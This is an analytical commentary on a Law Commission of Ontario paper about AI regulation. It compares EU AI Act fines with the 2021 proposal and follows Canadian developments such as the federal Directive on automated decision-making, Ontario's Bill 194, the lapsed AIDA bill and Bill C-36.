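The European Commission's proposal sets three levels of fines for breaches of its rules. At each level, the maximum for a company is a fixed sum or a share of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The final AI Act kept three levels but changed the figures and moved one important breach to a different level.

| Breach | Commission proposal, 2021 | AI Act, 2024 |
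|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €30 million or 6% | €35 million or 7% |
| Data rules in Article 10 | €30 million or 6% | €15 million or 3% |
| Most other duties | €20 million or 4% | €15 million or 3% |
| Misleading information to authorities | €10 million or 2% | €7.5 million or 1% |

The Law Commission of Ontario and the chair welcomed the severity of these fines, which exceeded those for breaches of EU data protection law. They reasoned that heavy penalties were needed because many providers would check their own systems and might not do so honestly. They drew particular attention to the top rate for poor data governance, because it turned good practice into a serious legal duty. Legislators later removed the top rate for this breach. A company with a turnover of €2 billion that trained a high-risk system on badly unrepresentative data now risks a fine of €60 million, down from €120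 million under the draft. For smaller companies, the maximum is now the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage of turnover. Each member state decides whether and how far its public authorities can be fined, so a welfare agency that misuses a tool may pay nothing.

The paper states that Canada's Directive has no fines "or any administrative sanctions". It is right about fines, but section 7 of the Directive's 2021 text provides for measures by the Treasury Board and refers to a framework of consequences for institutions and individuals. A few lines later, the paper itself quotes Scassa mentioning sanctions internal to government. It would be more accurate to say that the Directive has no penalty that an outsider can trigger.

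The Secretariat's 2024 review proposed deleting section 7 because the Policy on Service and Digital, the broader policy to which the Directive belongs, already covers consequences. The review focused more on checking whether departments comply. Before a system launches, the responsible assistant deputy minister would have to approve a summary of how it meets the Directive and send it to the Secretariat, which would publish an overview each year. Departments would still be reporting on their own compliance. The assessment tool's page now cites this requirement as section 6.5.2, so some form of it is probably in force.

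Fines go to the state and do not compensate victims. The Law Commission of Ontario and the chair criticized the European draft for having no liability rules for people harmed by AI systems. They thought it should at least have referred to the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, which itself needed amending. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and to show that a system's fault had caused their loss. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

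The EU replaced the 1985 directive with the Product Liability Directive of 2024, which expressly covers software, including AI, in products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation under it for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so a woman who wrongly loses income support would have to seek compensation under national law.

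## What lessons does the paper draw for Canada, and what has Canada done since?

The Law Commission of Ontario advises Canadian policymakers to regulate AI through binding rules, preferably legislation, with a common set of baseline elements. It urges Canada to deal quickly with the most dangerous uses and to write different rules for government and business. It also asks whether the European Commission's proposal will become a worldwide model, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did for privacy, and doubts that Canada will follow it. Since then the Treasury Board has widened the Directive and Ontario has passed a law on AI in its public sector, but a federal AI bill has failed.

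### Binding rules and legislation

The Law Commission of Ontario and the research chair reject the view that regulation holds back innovation. They argue that the public often mistrusts AI, and that clear rules make systems safer, more useful and easier to accept. Canada has spent heavily on AI research, and they say it should protect that investment by making the results trustworthy. Their case against relying on ethical guidelines is weaker. They note that the Canadian government and the European Commission both chose binding rules, and they agree with that choice, but it doesn't show that guidelines failed.

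Ontario publishes a catalogue of the algorithms its ministries use, and in 2021 the Law Commission recommended making disclosure compulsory. According to the Law Commission of Ontario's *Submission To Government of Ontario Bill 194 Consultations* (2024), the catalogue listed eight tools in March 2021, including a COVID-19 self-assessment, and the same eight in June 2024. It seems more likely that ministries didn't report new systems than that they adopted few.

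The paper contradicts itself about the Directive's status. It first cites the Directive as an example of binding rules, then two pages later calls it "non-mandatory" and groups it with the Montreal and Toronto declarations on AI ethics. The first description is correct because departments must comply. The paper may call the Directive non-mandatory because outsiders cannot enforce it. That limit on enforcement is one reason the paper prefers legislation. A statute would also give the rules a firmer foundation, and the government could not change them without legislative and public review.

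### Ontario's Act

Ontario's Bill 194, the *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024*, is a useful test of the argument for legislation. It received royal assent on 25 November 2024. Its first schedule, the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, applies to provincial and municipal institutions, children's aid societies and school boards.

Under section 5, an organisation that uses AI must inform the public, adopt an accountability framework, manage the risks and avoid any use that the regulations prohibit. Section 6 also requires oversight by an individual. But these duties apply only to the organisations and in the circumstances that cabinet prescribes by regulation. The Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025) brought the AI sections into force on 29 January 2025, but they impose no duties without such a regulation.

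The first two regulations under Ontario's Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, filed in March 2026, deal with cyber security and students' data. Hicks Morley's *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026), from a law firm, noted that neither covers AI. The Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act*, a web page on the requirements dated July 2026, lists no other regulations. In April, an official at the provincial privacy commissioner's office called the law "no more than an empty shell", according to Urosevic's *Ontario's AI Law is an 'empty shell', privacy watchdog warns* (2026). The OECD's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026), a policy database entry dated September, still describes the AI part as a set of powers to make rules.

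Even with regulations, the Act would do little for someone wrongly refused a benefit by a ministry using an AI tool. Under section 13, a breach does not affect the validity of any decision. Under section 12, the Act creates no private duty of care, the usual basis for a negligence claim. The person would be in much the same position as under the federal Directive. Legislation therefore brings legal accountability only if the legislature writes it in, and Ontario's cabinet can set most of the substance without returning to the legislature.

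The Law Commission made a similar objection ten days before royal assent. It told a legislative committee that the AI part was too brief, at a page and a half, and left nearly every important decision to regulations. It drafted amendments that would have added:

- human rights and procedural fairness to the aims in the preamble, which mentions only privacy
- a compulsory public register, and notice to people affected by AI-assisted decisions
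- a provincial impact assessment and risk categories
- an independent AI commissioner
- a review within two years

The Act as passed contains none of them. The Law Commission also asked the province not to exempt existing high-risk systems. Its 2021 paper had identified such an exemption as a weakness in the Directive.

Ontario does have some rules in force. Since July 2025, before collecting personal information, provincial institutions have had to assess in writing why they need it and what legal authority they have to collect it. A ministry that gathers personal data for a benefits-scoring program would normally need this assessment, though it concerns privacy rather than accuracy or bias. The ministry would also come under Ontario's Responsible Use of AI Directive, which sets requirements for ministries and provincial agencies. Ontario's operative AI rules are therefore in a directive,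 a form the paper describes as insufficient. Neither the assessment requirement nor the directive covers city governments. In January 2026, Ontario's privacy and human rights commissions also jointly released guiding principles for public bodies, which Lerners' *AI Governance Reimagined* (2026) describes.

### The baseline elements

The Law Commission and the chair list seven elements they consider the baseline for thoughtful AI regulation and an emerging standard for other Canadian governments. Ontario's Act is the obvious place to check for these elements.

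| Element in the paper's list | Ontario's Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI use and risks | Duty to inform the public, with content left to regulations |
| Risk criteria and mitigation | Duty to manage risks, with steps left to regulations |
| Impact assessments | Not mentioned |
| Identification or prohibition of high-risk systems | Power to prohibit uses, but no list |
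| Recognition and reduction of bias | Not mentioned |
| Remedies | None |
| External oversight | None |

The list works better as a set of goals than as a description of what Canada and Europe already shared in 2021, because the paper overstates their agreement on remedies, external oversight and the naming of high-risk systems.

### Coverage of the federal Directive

The paper said Canada urgently needed rules on unacceptable and high-risk uses of AI, especially in policing and the courts. The Treasury Board has done more to address another complaint, the Directive's narrow coverage. According to the Law Commission's submission, the Board extended the Directive from external to internal government services after a review completed in 2022.

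According to the Government of Canada's guide to the Directive's scope, federal employees now count as clients, so the Directive covers a program that screens CVs for a government job. It also covers pilot projects whose results affect real people. It applies to a system from before April 2020 if a department significantly modifies it, for example by applying it to a new group of clients, but a security patch would not count.

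The guide also partly addresses Teresa Scassa's concern about official choices that never formally count as decisions. It covers tools that estimate the probability of fraud in a transaction or sort applications by complexity using machine-generated criteria. Tools that support policy decisions are still not covered, although the guide encourages departments to comply voluntarily.

The Directive now applies to about 97 federal institutions, including the Department of National Defence. It does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, Invest in Canada, or the Canadian Armed Forces. Departments that cannot meet a requirement can ask a central review board for an exception. The guide lists many activities that the rules do or do not cover, but it has no list of activities that they forbid.

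None of these changes addresses AI use by provincial or municipal police. The Law Commission told Ontario's legislature that Bill 194 excluded police services, courts and tribunals, and so left out the riskiest public uses of AI. The claim about police seems too strong. The Act covers institutions under Ontario's municipal freedom of information law, which include police service boards, so cabinet could probably apply the AI rules to them, though it has not done so.

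In its project on AI in criminal justice, the Law Commission warned that predictive policing, facial recognition and automated risk scores for bail could come into use in Ontario without adequate safeguards. It listed false arrest and greater overrepresentation of Indigenous and racialized people among the likely harms.

### One law or two?

The paper gives conflicting advice on whether one law should cover both government and business. In assessing the European proposal, it says the two sectors may deserve different rules. But it also says Canada's separate regimes are hard to enforce because public and private bodies increasingly work together and exchange data, so a single "omnibus" law modelled on the GDPR would be easier to implement.

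Yet one of the paper's closing lessons is that public and private sector regulation "must be different". It argues that the Directive deals with administrative law and the public interest, and that many questions in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment make no sense for a company. It also cites the European proposal as evidence that the private sector needs its own framework, which is strange because the proposal covers both sectors.

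The two positions are compatible if the law sets common rules for building a system and adds duties for public bodies that use it. The AI Act roughly does this. A vendor of a high-risk program has the same duties whether it sells to a bank or a welfare agency, but the agency must also assess the program's effect on fundamental rights. Canada's Directive places duties only on the department, so the vendor's obligations depend on its contract with the department.

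In June 2022, seven months after the paper appeared, the federal government introduced Bill C-27 to try to fill the private-sector gap. The bill combined privacy reform with an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Foglers' *Table comparing Canada's proposed AIDA to EU's proposed AI Act* (2022) shows that section 3 of the proposed Act excluded federal government institutions. The section also excluded products and services controlled by the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies. Federal departments would have stayed under the Directive while companies came under the new Act, the separation the paper recommended.

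The Law Commission had concerns about other parts of the bill. It said the Act had only two levels of risk, high and low, a division the Law Commission had rejected in both 2021 and 2024. The Act would have created an AI and Data Commissioner, but the Law Commission noted that many people doubted the office's independence.

The industry minister proposed substantial amendments to the bill in November 2023, according to Mondaq's *What's new with artificial intelligence regulation in Canada and abroad*. Parliament had not passed it when the government ended the session on 6 January 2025, so the bill lapsed. This left Canada without broad federal regulation of AI, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) observed. Provinces have regulated some private uses of AI. Ontario's legislature, for instance, voted in March 2024 to make employers disclose when they use AI in hiring, which no other province had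 yet done.

### A "new GDPR"?

The Law Commission and the chair predict that the European proposal will "necessarily influence" other legislators. They say it was the first of its scale, and that American, Chinese and Canadian companies cannot do without the European market. But they doubt it will become a new GDPR for Canada, because law depends on culture, context and political will, and Canada is open to American influence as well as European. They think Canada might not want to go as far, or might prefer to act differently.

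These claims can both be true because they concern different kinds of influence. European rules bind Canadian companies that sell into Europe, even if Canada's Parliament ignores them. The paper's prediction that Europe may move other legislators "towards or away from" its approach is the weaker part of the argument, because almost any Canadian law would confirm it if moving away counts as influence.

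Events so far have supported the doubt about Canada. Canada came closest to following the European proposal with the failed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which Foglers reported had drawn inspiration from that proposal. The government has not revived the act. Within two weeks in June 2026, ministers presented a new AI strategy called "AI for All", a privacy bill, and a bill to bar children under 16 from social media, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*. The law firm Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation* points out that the privacy bill, C-36, has no AI part comparable to the Canadian act proposed in 2022. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, presented privacy protection as a pillar of the strategy.

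Bill C-36 would replace the privacy rules for the private sector and recognise privacy as a fundamental right. It would also give people rights concerning automated decisions, according to *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) by Parliament Audit, a civic project that tracks votes. These rights would matter to someone refused a loan by a bank's program, since the Directive does not cover banks. Parliament Audit gives maximum fines of $25 million or 5% of global revenue. Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, reports penalties of $10 million or 3%, which probably apply to less serious breaches.

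On the available evidence, none of this is law yet. The Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), the official record of the bill, showed it at second reading over the summer, with no debate held. In September, Rijo expected the autumn session to determine whether the bill would pass. The law professor Michael Geist estimates that even if it does, the new rules may not apply until about 2030.

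Bill C-36 is the third attempt at this reform. The first, Bill C-11, appears in the paper as a current initiative that "could have an impact" on AI systems. But Gowling WLG's timeline shows that the bill died when an election was called on 15 August 2021, three months before the paper came out.

European ideas have had more success in Canada when taken up individually. Ontario's Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The EU's AI Act has a very similar definition, and both follow the OECD's. In July 2026 the federal government opened a consultation on transparency for deepfakes, chatbots and AI agents, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches public consultations on AI transparency* (2026). The European proposal's transparency tier also dealt mainly with deepfakes and chatbots.

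In November, Saskatchewan introduced a bill on deceptive AI content that would require people to disclose their use of AI in certain circumstances (Kervin, 2026, *Saskatchewan introduces bill targeting deceptive AI content*). These measures overlap with the least demanding part of the European system but are not equivalent to its high-risk rules.

### Reception and later work

The paper received little visible attention in public debate. The University of Ottawa announced it, and the Law Commission of Ontario pointed readers to an article in *The Lawyer's Daily*, a legal newspaper. Neither is evidence that the paper changed any government's policy.

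The paper's arguments are easier to trace in the Law Commission's later work. Its 2024 submission on Bill 194 reuses the paper's case for legislation almost word for word, along with the warning about the American backlash against criminal justice algorithms. The submission copies the Directive's documentation duties for high-impact systems into a draft clause for Ontario. It also repeats the paper's mistaken claim that the Directive requires notice at every impact level.

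The submission is more cautious than the paper about regulating by risk, though it supports the approach in principle and says the Directive's four levels appear sound. It warns that an organisation assessing risk may weigh people's rights against efficiency, when human rights should, with rare exceptions, come first. A system can also violate someone's rights without being classed as high-risk. For instance, a program that gives disabled users slightly worse service might have a modest impact score and still be discriminatory.

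The Law Commission's main practical response is a Human Rights AI Impact Assessment, which it developed with the Ontario Human Rights Commission. Organisations use it to answer questions about discrimination and equal treatment, then to find ways to reduce any problems. This addresses the paper's criticism that the Directive does not explicitly require compliance with human rights law. The Law Commission urged Ontario to adopt the assessment as part of Bill 194, but the resulting Act does not mention it.

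The assessment is meant for private companies as well as public bodies. This is in tension with the paper's insistence on separate rules, at least on discrimination. An employer and a ministry that use the same CV-screening program need to ask many of the same questions about whom it rejects.
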